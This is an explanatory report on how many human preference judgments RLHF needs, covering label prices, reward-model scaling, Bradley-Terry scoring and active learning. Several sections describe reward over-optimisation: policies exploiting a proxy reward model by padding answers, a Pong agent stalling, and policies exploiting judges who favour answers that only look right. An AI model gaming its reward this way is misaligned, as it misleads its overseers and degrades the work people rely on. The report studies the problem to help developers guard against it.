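# How Many Human Judgments AI Oversight Needs, and When Their Cost Limits the Design

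## What a human judgment is, what it costs and when its scarcity matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's opinions of the systems' outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for what they want, such as a helpful answer or a fair summary. Most people who read two answers can still say which one they prefer. But each opinion takes somebody's time, and a language model in training produces far more text than any workforce could read. Developers therefore ration human opinions, and how they ration them shapes the training method.

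This report counts *human judgments*. A human judgment is one answer from a person about an AI output, such as a mark on a single step of a proof or a yes or no to whether a reply is safe. The most common kind in RLHF is the *comparison*, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. An *oversight scheme*, such as RLHF, is any procedure that uses human judgments to train an AI system or check its work.

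### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers usually start from a language model already trained to follow instructions by imitating good example answers. This model is the *policy*, a rule for producing a response to any prompt. Next, a person compares responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, gives a real example in which the prompt asked who the president of South Africa is. One model's answer was "Jacob Zuma". Another's named Cyril Ramaphosa and included a suggestion to check a recent source, and the person preferred it. The training record contains the prompt, the two responses and the person's choice.

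From thousands of such records the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which response a person would choose. It is often a pretrained language model with the last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, links scores to choices:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

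Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If they are 1.5 and 0.5, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance that the person picks A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Adding 100 to both scores changes no prediction because only the gap matters, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

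Then the policy trains against the reward model. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No person takes part in this loop. That makes it cheap, and it also makes it risky, because the reward model is a *proxy*, a measurable signal that developers optimise in place of what people want. It will be wrong in places where nobody supplied comparisons, and a policy under strong training pressure can drift into exactly those places. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In the standard form that Liu and colleagues give, the policy maximises

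average score − τ × KL(policy, starting policy)

where the KL divergence measures how differently the two models spread their probability over responses, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. (Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. They still need the comparisons.)

A choice between two responses has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. Usually it carries less. If the developers could already predict the choice with 73% confidence, it carries at most 0.84 bits. If people pick the better response only four times in five and err at random, the limit is 0.28 bits. Annotation forms sometimes collect more. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early project whose annotators used an eight-point scale of preference.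 An answer on that scale could carry three bits, but the project reduced it to a plain choice before training the reward model.

By this count, 20,000 comparisons contain at most 20,000 bits, or 2,500 bytes, which is about a page of plain text. So little information can steer a large model probably because the pretrained model already represents most of the differences between good and bad answers, and the comparisons only have to indicate which of them people care about.

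### The 2017 study

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled this approach up to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error. These systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and a person rewarding them directly as they acted would have had to sit through all of it. Christiano and colleagues called this "prohibitively expensive" and looked for a way to reduce the human feedback required by several orders of magnitude.

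They showed a person two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A reward model learned from the answers while the system kept training on the reward model's current scores. Contractors received only a sentence or two of instruction about each task and took three to five seconds per comparison.

On eight simulated-robot tasks the authors collected 700 human comparisons per task, and the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each and went less smoothly. The system learned a good deal on most games and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. The authors then tried behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in under an hour of human time, and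 another learned to run on one leg from 800. Overall they put the reduction in human interaction at roughly three orders of magnitude. (They also tried picking the clips on which several reward models disagreed, which on some tasks made the results worse.)

In the study, training on one Atari game took about a day on a rented machine and cost about $25. Some 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each. Since compute already cost about as much as the labels, the study argued that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns. That was correct for untrained people watching two-second clips, but it has not held for language models. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the compute for the final training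 runs of leading models.

### When a limit binds

A *binding constraint* is a limit whose relaxation would change which design is best. A limit can be severe without binding. One can test this by imagining the limit relaxed, say by doubling the allowance, and asking whether one would then choose a different oversight scheme or run the same one on a larger scale.

Human oversight could be limited by the number of judgments, the competence of the judges, or compute. The 2017 study is small enough to show how these limits differ.

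The number of judgments certainly constrained the first design choice, which was to use a reward model. If human attention had been free and unlimited, a person could have rewarded the system directly. A thousand times as much labour would have cost $36,000 per game instead of $36, and using a reward model avoided that cost.

With the reward model in place, the cost of human labels mostly stopped limiting the design. Free labels would have cut the cost of an Atari run from $61 to $25, a useful saving but no reason to train differently. More labels did help on some games, but using them didn't require a different design. In Breakout, with simulated judgments that always matched the game's own score, the system reached about 20 points, or 50 with enough labels.

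In Qbert, the judges' competence seems to have limited the system more than the number of answers did. A simulated judge eventually brought the system close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning, while real contractors' answers left it stuck on level one. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to judge. If they are right, another 5,500 answers of the same sort would have done little. Longer clips or contractors who knew the game might have helped.

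Compute is the limit when a developer has enough good judgments but cannot train a model large enough to make use of them. For example, a university group with a large donated dataset and a single graphics card would train a small reward model because the card cannot hold a larger one, and doubling the dataset would not change that choice.

### Judgments that last and judgments that do not

In principle, the human comparisons used to train a reward model need to be collected only once. The trained model can then score millions of responses for the cost of running it, so the human cost per response falls towards zero. Other judgments can't be reused. If a person must approve each release of a model, or each large payment an AI agent proposes, every new decision takes more human time.

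Evaluation often requires expensive judgments. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, people in the relevant occupation compare unlabelled pieces of work, such as one by a model and one by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The public part of the benchmark has 220 tasks, so one comparison per task would take more than 220 hours of expert time. A developer who wants the same evidence about next year's model has to pay for those hours again.

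For planning, the sum looks like this:

total cost = price × (comparisons to build the evaluator + fresh comparisons per decision × number of decisions)

If a developer uses 20,000 comparisons to build a reward model and 500 to check each new release, the checks for ten releases need a quarter as many comparisons as building the model did. After forty releases, the two totals are equal. With one release a day, checking overtakes building within six weeks.

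A planner who budgets for reward-model data as a single purchase will probably have to buy some of it again. As training changes the policy, its responses stop resembling the ones people compared, and the reward model has to score text unlike what it was trained on. Lambert reports a working assumption among practitioners that the best comparisons come from the current family of models, and points to Meta's Llama 2, for which data collection ran through 14 stages. In the 2017 study, when all the comparisons came from the start of training, the system sometimes learned to play Pong without losing points but also without scoring any, so the same volley went on and on.

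### Prices in 2026

Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference, as of 2026, at about $1 or higher, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. The same verdict from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate $1.30 to $1.55 per comparison for labour alone. Their estimate is less precise than it looks, because an earlier project reported in 2022 only that it had paid its crowdworkers at least $60,000, and they divided that minimum by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples the project collected.

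Some judgments cost less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison, from a team of fewer than 20 trained annotators who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a label cost 8.3 cents, but the task was to classify TikTok comments, which are quick to read.

Reading time explains much of the spread. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds (about seven minutes) to compare two long answers to deliberately difficult queries, roughly a hundred times as long as the 2017 contractors spent on a pair of clips.

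Hourly pay explains much of the rest. The TikTok study paid £9 an hour, about $12, through Prolific, a site where researchers recruit participants. Mercor, a company that hires people to produce training data for AI developers, quotes $12 to $25 in its *AI Trainer Salary* guide for entry-level work, which includes ranking AI responses. Experts get much more. Fortune (2026) found Mercor postings offering finance specialists up to $150 an hour, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offered that rate to civil rights attorneys. Across the whole market, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $50 from 3,262 rates advertised in early December. The same job board's *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median of $90 for mathematics and science roles open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance,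 its typical rates range from $24 on one platform to $300 on another, too widely for a single figure to be useful.

These are advertised rates, and they cover task-writing and other work besides comparisons. They are also a poor guide to what people take home. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million a day, or about $133 each.

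Multiplying pay by time gives a price per comparison, before fees:

| Hourly pay | One-minute comparison | Seven-minute comparison (419 seconds) | One-hour comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $12 (generalist) | $0.20 | $1.40 | $12 |
| $50 (median advertised rate) | $0.83 | $5.82 | $50 |
| $90 (mathematics and science) | $1.50 | $10.48 | $90 |
| $400 (top legal rate) | $6.67 | $46.56 | $400 |

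In the seven-minute column, a judgment costs $1.40 from a generalist and a bit over $10 from a scientist, close to the researchers' own estimates of "about $1" and "above $10". Who does the reading is probably enough to explain the gap.

Human judgments cost more than the wages paid for them. In the TikTok study, Prolific's fee added a third to what the participants earned. Buyers who go through a data company also pay for a learning period. Lambert describes a small contract as about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and expects a larger share of the early batches to be discarded than of the later ones.

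Paying more for judgments does not ensure that they agree, either. The *GDPval* experts spent an hour or more on each comparison and agreed with one another 71% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues had two of their own authors label the same 50 pairs for each of two tasks, and the two agreed on 80% of the helpfulness pairs and 60% of the summary pairs. Fifty pairs is a small sample, but random choices would have agreed about half the time.

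### A budget of 20,000 comparisons

A hypothetical developer plans to buy 20,000 comparisons to train a general-purpose assistant, at an assumed price of $2 each, for a total of $40,000. The price is based on the generalist row of the table, with $1.40 in wages for a seven-minute comparison plus a fee of one third, and is rounded up from $1.86. The total excludes the developer's own staff, the writing of instructions and any unusable batches.

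Reading 20,000 comparisons at seven minutes each takes about 2,300 hours, or six weeks for ten people working full-time. Short everyday prompts would take less time, so the developer could either save money or have some pairs judged twice.

The same $40,000 buys far fewer comparisons from judges paid $90 an hour. With the fee, a seven-minute comparison costs about $14, so the money buys some 2,900 of them. If each comparison takes an hour, as in *GDPval*, it buys about 330, enough to cover that benchmark's 220 tasks one and a half times, with none left for training.

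The main constraint on a $40,000 budget depends on what the assistant does. If it answers everyday questions, almost any careful reader can judge it, and the open question is whether another 20,000 comparisons after the first 20,000 would change the design. If it gives tax advice, a generalist may well prefer the more confident of two wrong answers. The limit is then the judges' competence, and the developer might do better with 2,900 judgments from accountants than with 20,000 from people who have to guess.

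## Estimating what a given number of comparisons buys

A developer with 20,000 comparisons might consider buying 20,000 more to improve the reward model and the policy trained with it. Researchers have measured many times how much more often a reward model correctly predicts people's choices when it is trained on more comparisons. How much the policy would improve matters more, but it is harder to estimate because a policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes, and past a certain point more training makes the policy worse.

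### Accuracy per doubling

A reward model's *accuracy* is the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response the person chose. Guessing gets 50%. At the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On conversations where crowdworkers had picked the more helpful reply, accuracy roughly followed

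accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The authors do not give the base of the logarithm next to the formula, but elsewhere in the appendix they put log(64) at about 4.2, so they are almost certainly using natural logarithms. Doubling D then adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about one percentage point. (With base-ten logarithms it would be less than half a point.) Doubling P adds about half a point.

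For a reward model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives 68.1% at 20,000 comparisons, 69.1% at 40,000 and 71.5% at 200,000. The last figure is an extrapolation, since the helpfulness data used for the fit included only about 96,000 comparisons. Starting from 20,000 comparisons, at $2 each, the first additional percentage point costs $40,000, the second $80,000 and the third $160,000.

The earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a similar gain from more data. Across seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, each doubling of the data added about 1.1 points. Each doubling of model size added 1.8 points, over three times as much as in the Anthropic formula. When Bai and colleagues trained their own models on the summarisation data, they found no simple trend, and behaviour changed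 abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters. About one point per doubling of the data is therefore a reasonable first guess for a new project, but the model-size term probably does not transfer.

A percentage point of accuracy also matters more than it seems, because accuracy can't get close to 100%. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63%. If people's choices are that hard to predict, a reward model with 70% accuracy may already have learned most of what is predictable.

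It is less clear how long the gains continue. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) point out in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that Meta's Llama 2 team was still seeing accuracy rise at 2.9 million examples. That is about seven doublings beyond 20,000, and at $2 each, that many examples would cost $5.8 million.

### The same number from a different dataset

Shen and colleagues also trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples each. The gain from doubling the data was largest on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, at 2.4 to 4.7 points. Larger models gained less from each doubling than smaller ones.

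Those figures are for held-out examples from the same dataset. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, more data often made no difference to scores and sometimes lowered them. Training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave better results there than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, the dataset Anthropic collected. SafeRLHF did best on the safety part of the test, HH-RLHF on reasoning, and a third dataset, UltraFeedback, on chat. A planner who knows what the assistant will be used for should probably match the prompts to that use before worrying about the number of comparisons.

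In the same study, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy even when the preferred and rejected responses were swapped in 30% of the training examples. If fewer than half the labels are wrong, and the errors are random, the majority still favor the right response. The reward models did become less confident, with predicted probabilities closer to 50%, but accuracy doesn't reflect this because it only measures which response scored higher. Policy training also uses the size of the score gap, so noisy labels may do more damage there than the accuracy figures suggest.

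The largest test of sheer quantity used data that nobody had to buy. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net upvotes as the preferred one. They trained models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tested them on three kinds of task:

- On adversarial tests, where the worse response contains a planted error or misses the question, the models kept improving with more data at every size.
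- On objective tests, such as mathematics and coding, the 72-billion model improved steadily. The 1.5-billion model did not improve on any of them, and the 7-billion model got worse on some of the harder ones.
- On subjective tests, where the right answer is whatever a person or an AI judge preferred, performance soon levelled off or declined at every size.

The third result seems to count against collecting opinions in bulk, but the paper suggests that style may be part of the explanation. Early in training, the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models relied heavily on length. Accuracy started at 82% on pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer and 57% where they had preferred the shorter one. Further training mostly improved accuracy on the second group, so the models came to favour long answers less. Some of the subjective tests reward length, and a model that has stopped favouring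 it scores lower on those. After a correction for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did beat the 7-billion one, but extra data still didn't help, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The StackExchange result is consistent with the Anthropic formula. Bai and colleagues trained and tested on choices by the same pool of crowdworkers, while the StackExchange voters were different people judging different material. More votes from one group help a model predict that group's choices, but at some point they stop improving its predictions of another group's.

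Training on the free votes first still helped. Wang and colleagues trained the same models on ordinary preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs, with and without the StackExchange stage. The gain was largest with the smallest dataset. With 7,000 pairs, the StackExchange stage raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score on a coding test from 60.8% to 69.3%. With 800,000 pairs, it raised the score from 72.2% to 73.5%. A developer with a small budget therefore has more reason than one with a large budget to start from a reward model already trained on public data.

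### The statistical baseline

Statisticians can prove how fast the error falls in a simplified setting. Suppose a pretrained network turns each response into a list of d numbers, called *features*, and is not trained further. The score is a weighted sum of the features, so training only has to find d weights. Liu and colleagues explain that this amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

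The error here is the squared difference between the predicted and true score gaps, averaged over the compared pairs. With n comparisons and d weights to estimate, the best error that any method can guarantee is proportional to d/n, since each weight contributes roughly 1/n. Doubling the comparisons halves this squared error, which makes the typical error in a score gap about 29% smaller.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA has 4,096 features and the 70-billion version has 8,192. With 20,000 comparisons, d/n is about 0.20 for the smaller model and 0.41 for the larger. An unknown constant multiplies both values, so only their ratio is meaningful, and it implies that the larger model needs twice as many comparisons for the same guarantee. In practice, larger reward models usually do better on the same data, presumably because their features are better, which the d/n rate doesn't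 account for.

People may care about only a few of the features. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) show that if only k of the d weights are nonzero, the best rate improves to (k/n) log(d/k). If 5% of 4,096 features matter, k is about 205 and k log(d/k) is about 614, compared with d = 4,096. Reaching the same error then takes roughly a seventh as many comparisons, ignoring constant factors.

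Trying every possible set of k features to find the best one is infeasible. The usual substitute is a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Yao and colleagues prove that this does nearly as well as an exhaustive search, provided that the features are not too strongly correlated. Their tests on real preference data showed smaller benefits than the theory might suggest. With a frozen one-billion-parameter network, the penalty improved accuracy by at least 3%. When they trained the whole network, as most developers do, the improvement was 0.9%. The share of weights in use also rose from about 4.5% with 800 comparisons to 7.5% with 3,200, so the features that matter may not be a small fixed set. Still, the penalty costs almost nothing to try, and a 0.9% improvement is close to what another $40,000 of comparisons would buy.

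### Over-optimisation

Accuracy measures how well the reward model does on responses like those people compared, but training moves the policy away from such responses. Suppose longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, so the reward model learned to score length highly. At first, the policy's longer answers are more thorough. Later, the policy pads them, and the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. This is an example of *over-optimisation*, which means training against a proxy past the point where the true objective stops improving.

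*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives an early demonstration with human judges. The researchers trained several policies against one reward model, letting each move a different distance from the starting point, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, their quality fell well short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries it scored highest were the ones people liked least.

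Measuring this precisely takes many human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of human judges. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the *gold reward*, the score that the experiment treated as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. The experiment then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

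They did this in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning. *Best-of-n* leaves the policy as it is, draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. For both methods, they used KL divergence to measure how far the result had moved from the original policy, in *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 responses comes to about 5.9 nats.

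Writing s for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R followed

best-of-n: R = s(α − βs)

reinforcement learning: R = s(α − β log s)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The α term dominates at first, so the gold reward rises. The β term represents the damage from exploiting the proxy, and it grows until the gold reward starts to fall. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at α²/4β when s = α/2β, so halving β with α unchanged doubles both the peak reward and the value of s at which it occurs. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and later tests showed that it held up to n = 60,000.

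More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, but α and β followed no simple pattern as the amount of data changed. Below a floor of about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but going over the same data four times did not. A larger reward model did not lower the floor much either. The paper suggests this may be a quirk of its set-up, since it contradicted other results from the same team.

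Fresh comparisons can also extend the useful range of training. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model built at the start of each, raises the final gold reward by βs log k. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round, so each reward model has to be as good as the first. Collecting 20,000 new comparisons for each of four rounds might meet that condition, but dividing a total of 20,000 into four batches of 5,000 probably wouldn't, unless each new reward model was also trained on the earlier batches.

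Training the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward.

The gold-model experiments don't capture errors in human judgment, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. People sometimes choose a response that only looks right, and a policy can exploit that too.

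### How the gain grows with data

The relation between the amount of data and the safe amount of training remained untidy until September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, then proposed that the best achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the *divergence budget*, a cap on how far training may move the policy, measured by KL divergence. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit.

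They derive this from a simplified model of training. Each response in a large pool has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is admissible with probability p. People compare M pairs of responses, which are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, so earlier results can't guide later comparisons. The policy then uses the results to pick an admissible response. Its gain is the expected reward of that response minus μ, the original policy's average reward.

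In this model the gain can never exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof has two halves, one for each limit.

**The divergence half.** The original policy knows nothing about the rewards, so the reward of its pick, minus μ, behaves like a draw from a bell curve centred on zero. For any positive number t, the average of exp(t × that draw) is at most exp(t²σ²/2). A standard inequality connects this to the trained policy: the average of any quantity f under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the log of the average of exp(f) under the second. Taking f to be t times the reward above μ gives

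t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

and so gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. This holds for every t, so one may choose the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is t = √(2K)/σ, and the result is gain ≤ σ√(2K). A policy that has to stay close to its starting point can't be very choosy, however much it knows.

**The data half.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. About every other response the policy has learned nothing, so it expects a reward of μ from each of them. Its gain therefore cannot exceed the expected reward above μ of the best admissible response that somebody compared (or zero, if all of those are below average). Call that excess Z. The average of exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of the averages for the individual responses, and on average at most 2pM admissible ones took part in a comparison. Hence it is at most (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logs gives

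gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

which has the same shape as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in the place of K. The same choice of t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The logarithm comes from the bell curve. The best of 100 responses is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above it. Generating a hundred times as many responses adds only 1.4 standard deviations because responses quickly become rarer the further they are above the mean.

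Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get reasonably close to the ceiling by taking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair. With M = 20,000, that means 200 responses and 19,900 pairs, and the answers put all 200 responses in order. If people's answers are noisy, the developer can rank the responses by how many comparisons each one wins. The formula for the ceiling contains log M, while the formula for this scheme contains log √M, which is half as large, so the two results differ by a factor of about √2 when M and K are large.

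### What ten times as many comparisons would add

Suppose first that every comparison is relevant to every prompt (p = 1) and that the divergence budget is large. With 20,000 comparisons, the ceiling is σ√(2 log 40,001), or 4.60σ. With 200,000, it is 5.08σ. Collecting ten times the data therefore costs an extra $360,000 and raises the ceiling by 10%. Doubling the data raises it by 3%. The achievable scheme improves at a similar rate. The best of the 200 responses that 20,000 comparisons can rank is about 2.7σ above average, and the best of the 632 that 200,000 can rank is about 3.1σ above.

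But p = 1 is unrealistic. A comparison between two poems says little about which of two tax answers is better. The authors describe p as a stylised measure of how well comparisons generalise from one prompt to another, and nobody has measured it for a real assistant. The smaller it is, the lower the ceiling and the more there is to gain from extra data:

| p | Ceiling at 20,000 comparisons | Ceiling at 200,000 comparisons | Increase |
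| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.60σ | 5.08σ | 10% |
| 0.01 | 3.46σ | 4.07σ | 18% |
| 0.001 | 2.73σ | 3.46σ | 27% |
| 0.0001 | 1.79σ | 2.73σ | 52% |

When p is small, only a few of the comparisons bear on any given prompt. At p = 0.0001, 20,000 comparisons provide about four relevant responses per prompt, and going from four to forty helps a lot. So the 10% figure suits an assistant with a narrow job, where one answer is much like another. A general-purpose assistant could gain considerably more from a larger purchase. (For p below about 0.02, the authors' proof that the ceiling is nearly achievable no longer covers 20,000 comparisons, so the lower rows are upper limits only.)

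### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with an updated version of the gold-model experiment. The gold model, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, stood in for people. It scored 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. Pairing the responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. The researchers then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any N.

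They fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M) to ten training sizes. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, and for the smallest proxy with clean labels it came out as follows:

| f(M) | R² |
| --- | --- |
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but the difference between √log M and log M is much less clear. √log M fitted significantly better with the two larger proxies and clean labels. log M fitted slightly better with the smallest proxy and noisy labels, where random errors reversed about a third of the comparisons. The results were much the same when an idealised form of reinforcement learning replaced best-of-N.

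Whether improvement follows √log M or log M hardly matters for budgeting. If both curves pass through the same points at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, going from 20,000 to 200,000 yields 34% of the improvement over that range under √log M and 37% under log M.

The constant a matters more. Because a is a free parameter, the good fit doesn't confirm the 10% figure. The √log M curve would give an 11% gain from ten times the data if a were zero, but a 56% gain if 600 comparisons had produced no improvement. A small p has much the same effect as a negative a, so the experiment is compatible with most rows of the table above.

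The curve also holds well from 600 comparisons upwards, so the floor of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found with GPT-3 models probably doesn't apply to newer ones.

The experiment has two limitations as a guide to buying human judgments. Its labels came from a model, and the paper leaves a test with human preferences to future work. The experiment also increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 pairs for each, so 20,000 comparisons cover only 67 prompts. A developer would normally spread that many over thousands of prompts, which might well work better, but the experiment didn't test this.

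### Setting the divergence budget

The law can also guide how far to train. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), more divergence cannot raise the ceiling, because the comparisons contain no further information about which responses are good. If K is much smaller, the developer has paid for information that the policy isn't using. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in step with log(pM).

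With 20,000 comparisons and p = 1, the upper limit is 10.6 nats. The scheme that ranks 200 responses needs only log 200, or 5.3 nats. With p = 0.001, the upper limit drops to 3.7 nats. Since p is unknown, these figures are not useful as settings. The change in the limit from one comparison budget to another is more useful, because p mostly cancels out. Ten times as many comparisons justify at most 2.3 more nats.

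The proof also doesn't show what happens when a developer overshoots. It assumes an ideal proxy that makes the best possible use of the comparisons, so extra divergence is wasted but harmless. But trained reward models make systematic mistakes, and optimizing too far against them lowers the gold reward. Overshooting is therefore probably worse than stopping early.

The improvement from a given number of nats also depends on the method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverges much further from the original policy than best-of-n does for the same improvement. Best-of-n searches close to the original policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the previous step produced, so the divergence builds up. A limit worked out for best-of-n would therefore stop reinforcement learning much too soon. In their experiments, the KL penalty worked like early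 stopping, limiting how far training went without improving the gold reward at a given divergence.

Human comparisons are the dependable way to find the peak. A developer can save the policy at five points during training and have people compare each version with the starting model 500 times. At $2 each, the 2,500 comparisons cost $5,000, and they give each win rate a standard error of about two percentage points. That should be enough to detect a clear decline in the win rate, but not to locate the peak exactly.

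### Is 20,000 enough?

For the assistant that answers everyday questions, another 20,000 comparisons would add about one point of accuracy. They would also raise the ceiling on the policy's gain by about 3% if p is close to 1, or by more if p is smaller. Nothing in these results suggests that the developer would then choose a different oversight scheme instead of running the same one with slightly more training. So the number of comparisons probably doesn't limit the design here, and the choice of prompts deserves more attention.

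These curves come from other people's work, but the developer can check them cheaply by buying comparisons in stages. After the first 5,000, they can train reward models on 1,250, 2,500 and 5,000 comparisons and measure how much accuracy each doubling adds. This needs a large test set, because with 2,000 held-out comparisons and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about one percentage point, as large as the gain they are looking for. Scoring all the models on the same held-out pairs helps, since much of the noise is then common to all of them.

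The tax assistant's developer could spend the $40,000 on 20,000 judgments from generalists or on about 2,900 from accountants. By the Anthropic formula, the smaller number lowers accuracy by about three points. With p = 1, it lowers the ceiling by 10%, from 4.60σ to 4.16σ. Both calculations assume that the two groups' labels are equally good. If generalists fall for confident wrong answers, collecting more of their labels won't fix that. A 10% lower ceiling looks like a good trade for judges who can recognise a correct answer. The trade gets worse if the tax questions have little in common with one another, and at p = 0.001 the ceiling falls by 28%.

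## Choosing which outputs to put before people

The developer can save a great deal of work by using people's earlier answers to choose which pair of responses to show them next. Ranking 200 responses by comparing every pair takes 19,900 comparisons. If people's answers were perfectly consistent, merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm, would produce the same ranking with at most 1,345, because it skips every pair whose order already follows from earlier answers.

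*Active learning* applies this idea to training. It means choosing which items to put before people so that each judgment teaches the most. (The √log M ceiling assumes that nobody chooses pairs this way, so it doesn't apply here.) For comparisons, active learning is a loop:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. For every possible pair, the developer estimates how uncertain the reward model is about which response a person would choose.
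3. People compare the pairs whose answers should reduce that uncertainty most.
4. The reward model trains on the answers, usually the policy does too, and the loop starts again.

The second step is the hard one because a prediction of 50% can mean two different things. Suppose a developer has trained four reward models on slightly different data. For one pair of responses, all four predict a 50% chance that a person picks A, and for another, two predict 10% and two predict 90%. The average is 50% for both pairs, but the first may be two equally good answers, in which case a person's choice is a coin toss and the developer learns almost nothing from it. The predictions for the second pair have a variance of 0.16, and a person's answer gives evidence about which models are wrong. Most active learning methods for comparisons therefore select pairs with high variance between models.

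### The 2017 test

To choose which pairs of video clips people would compare, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most. In tests with simulated answers, selecting pairs this way gave worse performance on some tasks than choosing them at random.

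They called their measure of uncertainty a crude approximation. Three models give only a very rough estimate of variance, and high variance doesn't mean that a human's answer would be useful. The models may disagree most about an odd clip of a robot lying on its back, even if the policy will soon stop producing clips like it. They wrote that they would ideally have chosen queries by the expected value of the information.

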